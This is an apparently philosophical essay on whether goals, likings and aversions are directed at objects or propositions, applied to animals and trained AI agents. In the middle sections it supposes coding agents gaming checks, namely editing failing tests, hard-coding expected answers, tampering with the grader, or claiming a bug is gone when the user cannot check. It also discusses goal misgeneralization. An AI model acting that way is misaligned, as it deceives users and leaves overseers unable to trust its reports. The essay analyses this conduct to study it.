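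Other quantifiers behave the same way. "John likes exactly two cities" requires two particular cities that he likes. "Sam hates that exactly three horses crossed the finish line" can be true when Sam has lost a bet on the number of finishers and doesn't care which horses they were. Letting the context choose the clause doesn't remove the difficulty. Perhaps "likes a cat" sometimes means liking that a cat is friendly and sometimes liking that a cat is a good hunter, but "a cat" is inside a clause both times, so an unspecific reading should still be available. Translating liking into beliefs and desires has the same difficulty, since these have unspecific readings too.

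A propositionalist might reply that a hidden clause follows "fears" and that a rule forces "a disease" out of it. But they would have to explain why the rule applies to "fears" and not to "wants". I think this is therefore a good argument against translation.

Mark Sainsbury's work, which Grzankowski and Montague summarise, gives a reason not to take this argument much further. Sainsbury thinks that we report an attitude by displaying concepts, and that these need only suggest the state of mind being reported. So "Galileo is thinking of the number seven" might be true because Galileo is thinking that seven is prime.

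With wanting, the evidence points the other way. Larson, den Dikken and Ludlow argue that "Max wants a bicycle" contains a silent verb, "to have", and a silent subject that linguists write as PRO and that here means roughly "Max himself". We can then write out the two readings of "Sally will want a car tomorrow" like this:

Sally will want [PRO to have a car] tomorrow.

Sally will want [PRO to have a car tomorrow].

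The second reading depends on the silent verb. "Sally will fear a dog tomorrow" has only one reading, as we'd expect if "fear" has no silent verb after it. The silent subject also makes the content of the want self-locating, as Lewis proposed for quite different reasons.

People also cite Richard Montague against propositionalism, but his point is narrower than Michelle Montague's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* groups verbs of searching with verbs of desire because both show all the usual marks of intensionality. Someone can seek the fountain of youth although there isn't one, and can seek a unicorn without seeking any particular unicorn. Richard Montague's semantics gives "seeks a unicorn" this unspecific reading without a hidden clause, and does the same for "want". But it is a theory of sentences and doesn't describe what is in the mind of the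 person seeking. It also doesn't explain the two readings of "tomorrow".

### The fear of dogs and the fear that they will bite

A propositionalist can give up on translating the reports and keep (B), the claim that liking and fearing depend on propositional attitudes. Grzankowski argues against (B) too, towards the end of *Limits of Propositionalism*. Suppose a friend gets wound up around dogs and says every time that he fears they will harm him. You point out that these dogs are small, on leads and sometimes toothless, and ask why he fears they'll harm him. He answers that he has a fear of dogs, like your fear of snakes. This seems to help explain his fear that they'll harm him. But if his fear of dogs consists in fearing that dogs will harm him, he has told you that he fears dogs will harm him because he fears dogs will harm him.

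A propositionalist might pick another basis and say that to fear a thing is to believe that it's dangerous. But if you're asked why you believe that snakes are dangerous, "because I fear snakes" can be an informative answer. Grzankowski thinks we can repeat this objection for any propositional attitude the propositionalist chooses, by looking for a case where the fear of the thing explains that attitude. The propositionalist could change the basis from context to context, but Grzankowski considers this "ad hoc if not desperate".

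I'm less sure that the recipe always works. If someone asks why a cup broke, "it was fragile" is informative, even though being fragile is roughly being apt to break. It rules out other explanations, such as a hammer blow. Similarly, if a friend who is afraid of a terrier says "I have a fear of dogs," you learn that he isn't responding to anything about this particular dog. A propositionalist can say that he has a standing fear that dogs will harm him, which explains why he is now afraid that the terrier will.

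Grzankowski would presumably ask next about the standing fear. Perhaps the friend also crosses the road to avoid dogs, dislikes pictures of them and believes the worst of every breed. If one state causes all of this, it's natural to call it his fear of dogs, and hard to say which proposition is its content. If these are separate habits, "fear of dogs" is just a convenient label for them. To find out which is true of him, we would need to know whether the habits have a common cause, and we can't learn that from intuitions about which answers sound informative.

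### Properties as objects, and attitudes for every relation

Even if the friend's fear of dogs explains his other fears, we can predict little about what he will do just from knowing that he fears dogs. Objectualists can add the missing detail in two ways.

One option is to let the objects of attitudes be properties. If Tim likes to taste chocolate and Lou likes to look at it, we can say that Tim likes its taste and Lou likes its look. Sinhababu answers with two more people. Teresa likes tasting things, but only if they both look and taste like chocolate. Lisa likes looking at things, but only under the same condition.

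| | What the thing must be like | What the person likes to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tim | Tastes like chocolate | Taste it |
| Lou | Looks like chocolate | Look at it |
| Teresa | Looks and tastes like chocolate | Taste it |
| Lisa | Looks and tastes like chocolate | Look at it |

All four seem to like different things. If the object of a liking is what the thing must be like, Teresa and Lisa like the same thing. If it is the property the person interacts with, Tim and Teresa like the same thing. We need both columns to tell all four apart, and the right-hand column gives a relation between the person and the thing.

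An objectualist could put the relation into the property, so that Teresa likes *tasting something that looks and tastes like chocolate*. This separates the four, which the property can't do without the relation. But Teresa herself would have this new property, which makes it the kind of object that Lewis gave to desires and that Sinhababu is willing to call propositional, so the objectualist would be conceding Sinhababu's point. Grzankowski's own use of properties avoids this dilemma because it has a more modest purpose. When someone fears the mangy dog, the property of being the mangy dog classifies their fear by which thing it represents and isn't meant to predict what they'll do.

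The other way is to divide desire into wanting-to-eat, wanting-to-own and so on, each with a plain object. Besides his objections about simplicity, Sinhababu considers what would happen if objectualists divided belief in the same way, and the results are odd. The belief that cyanoacrylate, the main ingredient of superglue, dissolves in acetone might be an attitude of believing-to-dissolve-in-acetone, directed at cyanoacrylate, or an attitude of believing-to-dissolve-cyanoacrylate, directed at acetone. These would be two different attitudes, but intuitively there is only one belief.

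Brentano's theory would avoid this problem, since it has a single attitude of believing in things, and Uriah Kriegel has recently tried to show that it can paraphrase every kind of statement. However, Grzankowski and Montague acknowledge that objectualists still need a rigorous account of the logical relations among attitudes without propositional content to defend their view satisfactorily. Lewis pointed to the same gap when he asked how a want could combine with a belief if their objects were of different kinds.

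Is wanting-to-eat the meat just wanting that one eat the meat, written differently? Morton, in *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, makes a remark that helps here. If we introduce a separate two-place relation for every property, he says, we replace one attitude with infinitely many relations. What we need is one relation with three places. Applied to Rover, that gives:

Wants(Rover, eating, the meat)

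If we treat "eating" as a separate part of Rover's desire for the meat, we can replace it with "owning" or "burying", or change the object and keep the verb. The pair of eating and the meat then plays the same role as "that I eat the meat", so an objectualist who accepts the pair has in effect accepted a proposition. Refusing to separate the verb is a real alternative, but the objectualist must then treat every kind of wanting as a separate fact about Rover.

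Whether a goal is better described as directed at a thing or at a proposition depends on what the subject can do. Elisabeth Camp proposes several features that distinguish the way propositions combine their parts, including that it works for a wide range of parts and that its results can become parts of further combinations. A coding agent that can create, rename, hide or delete a test on request, and can obey the instruction to make the tests pass without editing them, seems to combine verbs and objects in this way. Giving it a separate attitude for each verb would be strange. But a fixed habit left by training might not recombine with anything. If the poetry chatbot only ever mentions poems, "seeks-to-mention poetry" describes it as well as any proposition would.

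### Actions as the contents of intentions

Some philosophers think that the contents of intentions are neither things nor propositions. *Propositionalism about intention* defends the view that we intend acts, or "do-ables". It argues that this should be the default position, because of a metaphysical constraint that any account of intention must respect, and that propositionalists have not given good enough reasons to abandon it. The view is appealing because a coding agent that intends to run the tests would have to run them to fulfil its intention, and nobody can do the proposition that the agent runs the tests.

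An act isn't true or false, so it isn't a proposition. But an agent can perform it or fail to, so an intention to perform it has a satisfaction condition, unlike liking Sally. The intention's content also specifies what the agent will try to do, so "Rover intends to eat the meat" is as useful for predicting Rover's behavior as "Rover desires that he eat the meat".

Brewer takes a similar view of desires *to* do things. He says he might want to go fishing because of the tasty trout, the mountains or the cool rushing water. The proposition that he goes fishing doesn't capture these differences. Sinhababu points out that the infinitive "to go fishing" doesn't capture them either. Both views would have to mention some further desire, such as a desire for trout, so this example doesn't favour one over the other.

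Accidents don't help decide between the two views either. Suppose an agent intends to delete a directory, but another program deletes it first. The directory is gone, but the agent hasn't done what it intended, so a propositionalist must say the agent intended that it itself delete the directory. Now suppose the agent runs a script for another purpose and the script deletes the directory. The agent has deleted the directory, but hardly in the way it intended. Both views need to add that the act must come about because of the intention.

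The do-ables view easily explains why nobody can intend that two be prime or that it rained yesterday, since these aren't things to do. A propositionalist has to add a rule that excludes them. But a manager can intend that her team finish by Friday, and on the do-ables view this has to be an intention to see to it that they finish.

These acts are close to Lewis's properties. An agent either deletes the directory or doesn't, so deleting it is a property the agent has or lacks. If beliefs also have such properties as their objects, an intention to delete the directory can combine with a belief about how to do it. The main difference is that Lewis's properties also include properties that aren't acts, like being left unmodified. A goal may concern one of those, or an outcome such as the tests passing, even if each step towards it is an act. So the same agent could have the goal that the tests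 pass and the intention to edit the parser.

### What liking and aversion would be in a trained model

For a model to like poetry in the objectualist's sense, something in it would have to represent poetry without representing it as being any particular way. Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, explains how this could happen, using the hypothesis that thinking takes place in a language of thought. A belief involves a mental sentence, which is true or false, while fearing or liking something involves only a mental name, which is neither. A mental name can lack a bearer, so one can fear Pegasus. Two mental names can also stand for the same thing. Lex Luthor's fear is attached to the name "Superman" but not to "Clark Kent", so he avoids places where he believes Superman is, but doesn't avoid the *Daily Planet* when he believes Clark Kent is there. His fear leads to a plan only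 when combined with a belief, such as one about where Superman is.

In a model, then, we would look for a representation of poetry that makes the model favour anything it classifies as involving poetry. This is a claim about structure as well as behaviour, but behaviour could still give us some evidence. For any supposedly objectual attitude, Sinhababu advises finding out which relations to the object have an effect and which don't. We could test the chatbot with conversations where it might compose a poem, quote one, praise a user's poem, or keep a file of poems when clearing a disk. If it only tries to compose, we should say that it wants to compose poems. If it favours poetry in all of these cases, the propositionalist needs either a long list of goals or a proposition that covers the whole list. Sinhababu's most general formula is that desiring *x* is desiring that some state of affairs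 involving *x* obtain. But the burning of every book of verse is also a state of affairs involving poetry, so this formula doesn't distinguish a liking from an aversion.

The long list might still be correct, and a case in Schiller's *Acts of Desire* suggests how one state could produce it. Schiller is waiting for a bus to a lunch party and thinking about a friend's vegan crab cakes. He might want to have vegan crab cakes for lunch, or want his friend to serve them, or want to taste any crab cake at all, and there is probably no best way of saying which. He suggests that the desire gets its content from a feeling, such as a craving for something salty and crabby, together with his beliefs about what would satisfy it. Someone with the same craving but different beliefs would want something else. Schiller offers this as a way to keep desire propositional, but he also says that, intuitively,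 the person at the bus stop doesn't seem to have a propositional attitude at all.

If a model's liking worked like this, its goals should change when its beliefs do. If the chatbot were given a file system, it should acquire goals about files of poems without being trained to. We could also train it to stop steering conversations towards verse, and see whether it stops picking poets as characters in its stories. If the two habits weaken together, they probably share a source. That would support Montague's idea that liking comes first, although the source could still be a very general propositional goal.

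The comparison with people is weakest when it involves feelings. Sinhababu explains liking in terms of pleasure, and Schiller explains desire in terms of a feeling. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents probably have no felt pleasure, so a model's liking for a thing might be only a tendency to attend to it and favour it.

Morton shows how much of an aversion can survive without feeling. In one example, Toby is afraid of a small spider on the floor, and he keeps glancing at it and holds his hat down on his head. Morton analyses his fear that the spider will jump on him as keeping track of which acts would protect him if it did. Toby might do this without noticing that the spider is what makes him nervous. A coding agent could be averse to a company's live database in the same sense. It might back up the database before touching it, prefer read-only commands, and ask for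 permission more often than usual. Each precaution guards against a different event, which we'd state with a proposition, but all of them concern the same database.

Forced choices between outcomes, like the ones Hao and Ho gave their models, are a poor way to find an attitude directed at a thing. Every option is a state of affairs, so whatever the model picks will look like a preference about what should be the case. To find out whether the agent is averse to the database itself, we would have to keep the database in the scenario and vary everything that could happen to it.

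## How a goal guides the choice of means

A coding agent that is averse to a company's live database still has to choose between precautions. A backup doesn't protect against a leak, and read-only access doesn't protect against a failing disk, so the choice depends on what the agent expects each precaution to prevent.

Philosophers usually describe the step from goal to action with a principle like this one:

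If someone wants *p* to be true and believes that doing *A* would make it true, then other things being equal, they will tend to do *A*.

Other things aren't equal if, for example, they know a better way of getting *p*, or if doing *A* would mean giving up something they want more. The principle works because *p* occurs in both the want and the belief. In Lewis's example of the man who enters a shop, *p* is being out of the rain. A thing such as dryness, or passing tests, can't fill both places. Sinhababu thinks it would be devastating for objectualism if it couldn't account for such inferences.

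### Adding up the outcomes

The principle covers a single goal and an agent that is sure what will happen. Most choices are between acts that might fail, and decision theory deals with these by giving each act a score. The formula is the one Lewis adapted to centred worlds, here with *o* standing for an outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o)

As before, P is probability and U is utility, which measures how much the agent wants an outcome. We expect the agent to choose the act with the highest total, which is called its expected utility.

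We can do this sum only if the outcomes are ways the world could be (including, as Lewis would add, ways the agent itself could be). One reason is that outcomes need probabilities. We can assign a probability to rain tomorrow, but not to an umbrella unless we say what might happen to it.

The outcomes must also exclude one another and cover every possibility, or their probabilities won't add up to one. A proposition and its negation meet this requirement, since a particular test either passes or doesn't. A test itself has no negation, and a passing test and a failing test can exist in the same project, so the two aren't alternatives.

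The probability function P and the utility function U have to apply to the same items. An objectualist might give chocolate a utility of 5 and liquorice a utility of 2. But probabilities belong to events, such as getting the chocolate or watching someone else eat it, and we can't work out how much the agent wants either event from the utility of chocolate alone.

Textbooks describe gambles by their prizes, such as an even chance of a car or a goat. This is harmless because everyone assumes that the winner gets to keep the prize. When the winner's relation to the prize is the same for every prize, leaving it out doesn't change the calculation. So an objectualist can use expected utility too, as long as the relation never varies, but it does vary for a coding agent.

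### Repairing the code or editing the test

Suppose that a test is failing and the agent has two options. It can attempt an honest repair, which succeeds with probability 0.3, or it can edit the test so that it passes whatever the code does. If the repair succeeds, the code meets its specification (the description of what the program should do) and the test passes. If the repair fails, neither happens. These are the probabilities:

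| | Code meets the specification, test passes | Code doesn't meet it, test passes | Code doesn't meet it, test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Editing the test | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent's goal is that the code meet the specification, only the first outcome has a utility of 1 and the others have 0:

EU(repair) = 0.3 · 1 + 0 · 0 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3

EU(edit) = 0 · 1 + 1 · 0 + 0 · 0 = 0

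If its goal is that the tests pass, the middle outcome is worth 1 as well:

EU(repair) = 0.3 · 1 + 0 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3

EU(edit) = 0 · 1 + 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

The agent believes the same things in both cases, but the two goals lead it to do opposite things.

Real agents may care somewhat about both. Let the middle outcome have a utility of *u*, between 0 and 1. The repair still has an expected utility of 0.3, and editing the test has a utility of *u*, so the agent edits the test if *u* is greater than 0.3. On an easier bug, where a repair succeeds with probability 0.9, it edits the test only if *u* is greater than 0.9. An agent with a *u* of 0.5 would therefore repair the easy bug and edit the test for the hard one, without any change in what it wants. Someone who had only watched it work on easy bugs would have little reason to think that it cared about the test result for its own sake.

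Now suppose we say only that the agent wants passing tests. We can't fill in the utilities, because we don't know what relation to passing tests it wants. If it wants there to be a passing test somewhere in the project, the best act is to add a test that checks whether 1 equals 1. If it wants to see a report of passing tests, it can open last month's log. If it wants its own repair to make the tests pass, it should repair the code. "Wants passing tests" is a fair description of all these agents, so we can't use it to rank the acts for any of them.

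The same method gives predictions for other goals. Suppose a separate program, the grader, runs the tests and sends the agent a score. Suppose also that a user reads the changed files and would reject an edited test. In an ordinary session, an agent that wants a high score from the grader edits the test, as does the agent that wants the tests to pass. An agent that wants the user to be satisfied repairs the code. The table shows what to expect if we change one circumstance at a time and the agent knows about the change.

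| The goal is that … | Tests locked | Grader off | User cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| the code meet the specification | Repairs the code | Repairs the code | Repairs the code |
| the tests pass | Writes code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers | Edits the test | Edits the test |
| the grader give a high score | Does the same, or tampers with the grader | Tries to turn the grader on, or stops work | Edits the test |
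| the user be satisfied | Repairs the code | Repairs the code | Claims that the bug is gone |

No single change separates all four goals. Turning off the grader separates the agent that wants a high score from the one that wants the tests to pass, but we can distinguish an agent that wants a satisfied user from one that wants correct code only when the user can't check the code. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes identifying an agent's goal by which changes to its situation it adapts to, and gives the example of a language model that adjusts its answers to the user's political leanings. The model's goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. Those goals resemble the last two in the table, and a conversation that the model knows nobody will score could help to tell them apart.

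When an agent doesn't behave as we predicted, we may still be right about its goal. An agent that wants a high score will keep editing tests after the grader is switched off if it hasn't noticed the change. We therefore have to check what the agent believes before concluding that we were wrong about the content of its goal. Experiments that use this method on trained models face the same problem.

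### Attraction with a fixed approach

Objectualists can make use of the gamble with the car and the goat. If the relation is always the same, they can leave it out of the goal's content and build it into the mechanism that chooses the means. They then need only one kind of attraction, rather than a separate attitude for every verb.

A simple agent of this kind has a representation of passing tests, an attraction to whatever that representation picks out, and a fixed routine for approaching it. The agent makes a small change to the project, counts the passing tests, and undoes the change unless the count has gone up. Bacteria find sugar similarly, swimming on while the concentration rises and turning when it falls. Carruthers gives objectualists some encouragement in *Pleasure and Desire*, since he holds that affective desire, the kind connected with pleasure, is distinct from the goal states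 that many philosophers confuse it with.

This machine could repair bugs nobody had seen before, in an unfamiliar programming language, starting from any state of the project. If a colleague broke the tests again, it would start making repairs again. A programmer watching it might well say that it wants the tests to pass, although it has no beliefs about the effects of its changes.

A machine that keeps only the changes that raise the number of passing tests fails when that number has to fall before it can rise. Suppose the last failing test can be fixed only by replacing an old library, and removing the library makes forty other tests fail until the new one is in place. When the machine removes the library, the count falls, so the machine puts the library back. A dog that smells meat through a fence has the same problem if the gate is behind the dog, because it has to move away from the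 meat to reach it. The machine also can't safely find out how deleting the live database would change the count, because it learns the effect of an act only by performing it.

To deal with these cases, the objectualist can have the machine predict how many tests will pass after each possible series of changes and pick the series with the highest number. This is the best version of the proposal. The machine will replace the library and leave the database alone, and it can handle uncertainty by averaging over its predictions. But those predictions can be true or false, so the objectualist has accepted propositional beliefs. This is a small concession for philosophers like Montague, who accepts such beliefs anyway. The attraction remains objectual, since it attaches to passing tests and doesn't include any verb.

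Even so, the routine still contains the verb, because it always chooses acts that lead to having as many passing tests as possible. This becomes clear when a user asks for something else, such as checking a test by putting an old bug back into the code to see whether the test fails, as programmers sometimes do. An agent that could choose acts only by how many passing tests they led to would never do this unless it expected more passing tests later as a result. It also couldn't aim to leave the passing tests exactly as they are, or to move them to another folder.

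The objectualist could add an attraction to failing tests and a switch that turns it on when the user wants to check a test, but each new request would need another attraction or switch. An agent that can follow an unfamiliar request, such as "make exactly two of these tests fail", must be able to build the right target from the words. That requires the free combination of verbs and objects that Camp associates with propositions. Attraction with a fixed approach therefore describes most coding agents poorly, even if it fits some of their habits.

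### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal acts because of the outcome it expects. They train the animal to do something for food, make the food unattractive, and watch whether the animal carries on. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. (Experimenters typically do this by injecting rats after they eat with lithium chloride, which makes them ill.) In the final test, the lever delivered nothing.

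The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Pressing produced no food during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. Both groups had earned the same food by pressing, so a habit formed by past rewards should have been equally strong in both. Later tests showed that the two aversions were similarly strong. The natural explanation is that the rats' pressing depended partly on a representation of the food it used to bring.

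*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the experiment in terms close to those of expected utility. A simulated animal earns a reward of 1 if it presses the lever and then enters the food magazine, and nothing if it does only one of these. Poisoning the food changes the reward from 1 to −1. An animal that looks ahead to the food should now give pressing a value of −1 and stop. If it just stored the value 1 during training, it should keep pressing until it has tasted the food again.

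Rats can behave either way, depending on how long they have trained. Adams found that after moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued, but after much more training, the devaluation makes no difference. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls this a seminal finding for telling habits from goal-directed behaviour, and lists replications in animals and people. The finding means that "the rat presses the lever to get food" may be true of one rat and false of another that presses the same lever at the same rate, and an observer who saw only the training sessions couldn't tell which was which.

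Overtraining turns goal-directed behavior into habit less dependably than that finding suggests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* reports that extensive training didn't make people insensitive to devaluation, perhaps because the experimenters told them which outcomes had lost their value and so got them thinking about outcomes. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had drunk some beforehand. The rats varied a good deal, and with further training some became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

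An objectualist can accept that the rats represent food. Perhaps the lever reminds the rat of the food, and if the food now disgusts it, the reminder puts it off pressing. That would be an association between two things, which can't be true or false. A better test uses one rod that a rat can push left for one food and right for another. The rod should remind the rat of both foods equally, so a rat that pushes less only in the direction of the food that now disgusts it must have connected that food with the act, as in "pushing left brings sugar", which can be false.

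Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, give reason to think that attraction and planning occur in the same animal. Thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar water. After a single session with the sugar water, eight rats were injected with lithium chloride at once and eight were injected six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected at once performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often.

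In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar water, and half of them then had a chance to taste it again. Tasting it reduced the first action but made no difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The second, which comes just before the reward, responds directly to the sugar water having become repellent, whereas the first depends on a value that the rat has to learn through tasting. The second action looks like attraction with a fixed approach, while the first looks more like an act chosen for what it leads to, though, surprisingly, a rat may not know how much it now dislikes an outcome until it meets it again. Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) draws partly on such experiments to separate desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, which affect action in a different way.

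When a lever appears just before food arrives, "sign-tracking" rats go to the lever and "goal-tracking" rats go to the food cup, although neither action brings the food. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that earlier studies found sign-trackers insensitive to devaluation of the food, while the goal-trackers in its own experiments remained sensitive even after extended training. Sign-trackers are about as close as real animals come to being drawn to a thing without regard to an outcome.

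Devaluation experiments do not, however, show whether a rat values food or eating food. The rats always ate or drank what they earned, so a utility attached to sugar would predict the same presses as one attached to the proposition that the rat drinks sugar water. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to devalue one relation to the food, such as eating it, without devaluing another, such as storing it. A rat that had eaten its fill might stop pressing for pellets it had to eat on the spot but keep pressing for pellets it could carry to its nest. We would then have to mention eating and storing to explain what it did.

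### Learning what leads to reward

Butlin's criterion for having a goal is easier to meet than the devaluation test. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, would qualify too. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched the pattern that goes with panda pictures, but it isn't pursuing anything.

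He compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. A move in such a game may earn no points but be necessary to reach a place where points can be earned. DQN could learn to make such moves because its outputs changed what it saw next. AlexNet's outputs did not affect which picture came next, and its training supplied the correct answer after each picture.

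On Butlin's view, a system is an agent, and has goals in his sense, if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value only if it uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

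The learning rule that DQN used, Q-learning, shows how this can happen without any plan. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it compares that estimate with what it has since observed:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

*R* is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount for later rewards. It then adjusts the old estimate to reduce the error.

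Suppose a coding program reads the error log, then edits the code, and gets a reward of 1 when the tests pass. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each correction is half the error. On the first run, reading the log brings no reward and leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 0, so the error is 0. Editing the code brings a reward of 1, so the estimate for editing rises to 0.5. On the second run, reading the log still brings no reward, but the best action in the next state now has an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for reading the log rises to 0.225 because of what reading it leads to.

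The Q-learner, however, stores only a number for reading the log. If the developers began to punish passing tests, that number would stay at 0.225 until the program had gone through the sequence again. In this respect the program is like an overtrained rat. R-Max, another algorithm Butlin discusses, keeps one table of which state follows from each action and another of rewards, and calculates the best sequence of actions from both. If someone changed an entry in its reward table, it could choose differently at once. Each entry in the table of actions amounts to a claim, true or false, about what an action leads to. R-Max therefore has something that fits the belief-desire principle, while a Q-learner satisfies Butlin's criterion without it. Butlin says his notion of a goal is not meant to capture what a person has in mind when acting, or the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed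 and habitual behaviour.

Language models that have only learned to predict text fail the criterion, because during training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Butlin thinks they could still supply part of what an agent needs. A chatbot that could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply and evaluate the conversations that might result could choose replies for their effects. A coding agent also seems to meet the criterion if developers reward it at the end of a long session in which every edit affects what it sees next. It still meets the criterion after its weights stop changing, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning.

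Oddly, the emphasis on history implies that two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Suppose developers record what a Q-learning program does in every situation and train a second network to do the same from those examples alone. Butlin holds that the copy isn't an agent, although anyone predicting its next move could treat it just like the original. This distinction matters little if we ascribe goals to predict behaviour, but it does matter if we want to explain why the system has its dispositions.

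An agent's learning history also doesn't determine which of the goals in the table it has. All four agents might have learned from the same reward for passing tests. Butlin's account would then give them the same standard of success, which is more reward, but wouldn't identify which outcome each agent now acts for. His criterion can therefore establish that a system has a goal in his sense while leaving largely open the content that matters for predicting what the system will do when the grader is off.

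Butlin requires more before he will call a goal a desire. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his later work, he appeals to Warren Quinn's example of Radioman. Radioman has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios, although he sees no value in doing so. The state fits the belief-desire principle, and its content is a proposition, that the radios be on. If Radioman doesn't really desire this, then the right content and the right effect on action aren't enough to make a state a desire. Objectualists could say that he has no desire because he isn't attracted to radios.

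### Wanting as overcoming obstacles

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says that a system wants an outcome in the "behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Wanting in this sense doesn't depend on feeling or history. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled off to find apples and plugged itself back in.

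In 2023, when language models were still poor at long projects, Soares argued that a system that can complete such projects will almost inevitably want things in this sense. Plans keep going wrong, and a system that changed its target after every setback would seldom reach any target. He added that the system's target need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its users ask for.

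Wants of this kind have propositional content by definition, since what a system brings about despite obstacles is an outcome. Which obstacles it overcomes also helps to show which outcome it wants. Critics argue that a chess program can plan without wanting to win, because it can beat you whatever moves you make but does nothing to stop you tipping over the board. But we could also conclude that it wants something narrower, that the game it represents end in checkmate, which doesn't involve the board on your table. Similarly, the coding agent that stops work when the grader is off shows that its goal is narrower than completing the task.

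A harder objection is that some systems will plan for whatever a user asks. A language model that can plan well for one outcome can usually plan about as well for its opposite. Given tools, it may overcome every obstacle to what the user asked for, and by Soares's definition it then wants that outcome. Yet the user can change what it wants by typing another request. Critics say that the usual arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't change so easily, and that his definition makes it tempting to mistake one kind for the other.

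Part of this dispute is about which system has the goal. The model, the request and the surrounding program may together pursue an outcome that the model alone does not. That seems right for many coding agents, and it means the goal's content depends partly on what the user wrote. But "make the tests pass" doesn't specify whether passing an edited test would count, so if the agent reliably refuses to edit tests, or reliably edits them, something in the trained model or the surrounding program must explain that behavior.

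Critics also object that whatever a system does, it maximises expected utility under some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of acts and 0 to every other. An agent that repairs the code on Monday, edits the test on Tuesday and deletes the project on Wednesday is then a perfect maximiser, with the goal that it do those things in that order. That goal is a proposition, but nobody could have used it on Tuesday night to predict the deletion. Attributing a goal such as "that the user be satisfied" is more useful because it commits us to a prediction about what the agent will do in the next session in which the user can't check, and that prediction could be false.

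## What models pursue when circumstances change

If correct code, passing tests, a high score and a satisfied user always occur together, agents that each pursue a different one of these will behave alike. Such outcomes often do occur together during training. To find out which one a trained model pursues, researchers test it afterwards in situations where some occur without the others.

Experiments bear directly on the dispute about content only if they vary the relation to an object, such as eating it or saving it, and researchers have mostly varied the object instead. Suppose that a child has always found sweets in a red tin. If we move the sweets to a blue tin and the child still reaches for the red one, we learn which object the child is after. Objectualists can say that the child is drawn to the red tin, and propositionalists that the child wants to have it, so both predict the same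 reach. Now suppose we leave the sweets alone and let the child choose between eating them, saving them and giving them to a friend. The object is the same each time, so the object alone can't explain the choice.

### The coin and the end of the level

An early example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, dodging enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes training a small neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent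 in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that this small advantage may come just from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

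A little variety in training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but "the agent is drawn to the end of the level" and "the agent wants to be at the end of the level" fit the result equally well. The same is true of a maze experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour therefore mattered more than shape in picking out the target, but the result doesn't show what the agent wanted to do with the target, since all it could do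 was go there.

One experiment came closer to varying a relation by testing whether the CoinRun agent was seeking the wall. The researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could stay beside it or pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time, still heading right. So it wasn't seeking the wall, and it is hard to name any other thing it was seeking. "Being as far right as possible" describes its behaviour well, but that is a property of the agent, the kind of property Lewis took to be the object of desire. An objectualist might reply that running right isn't a goal at all.

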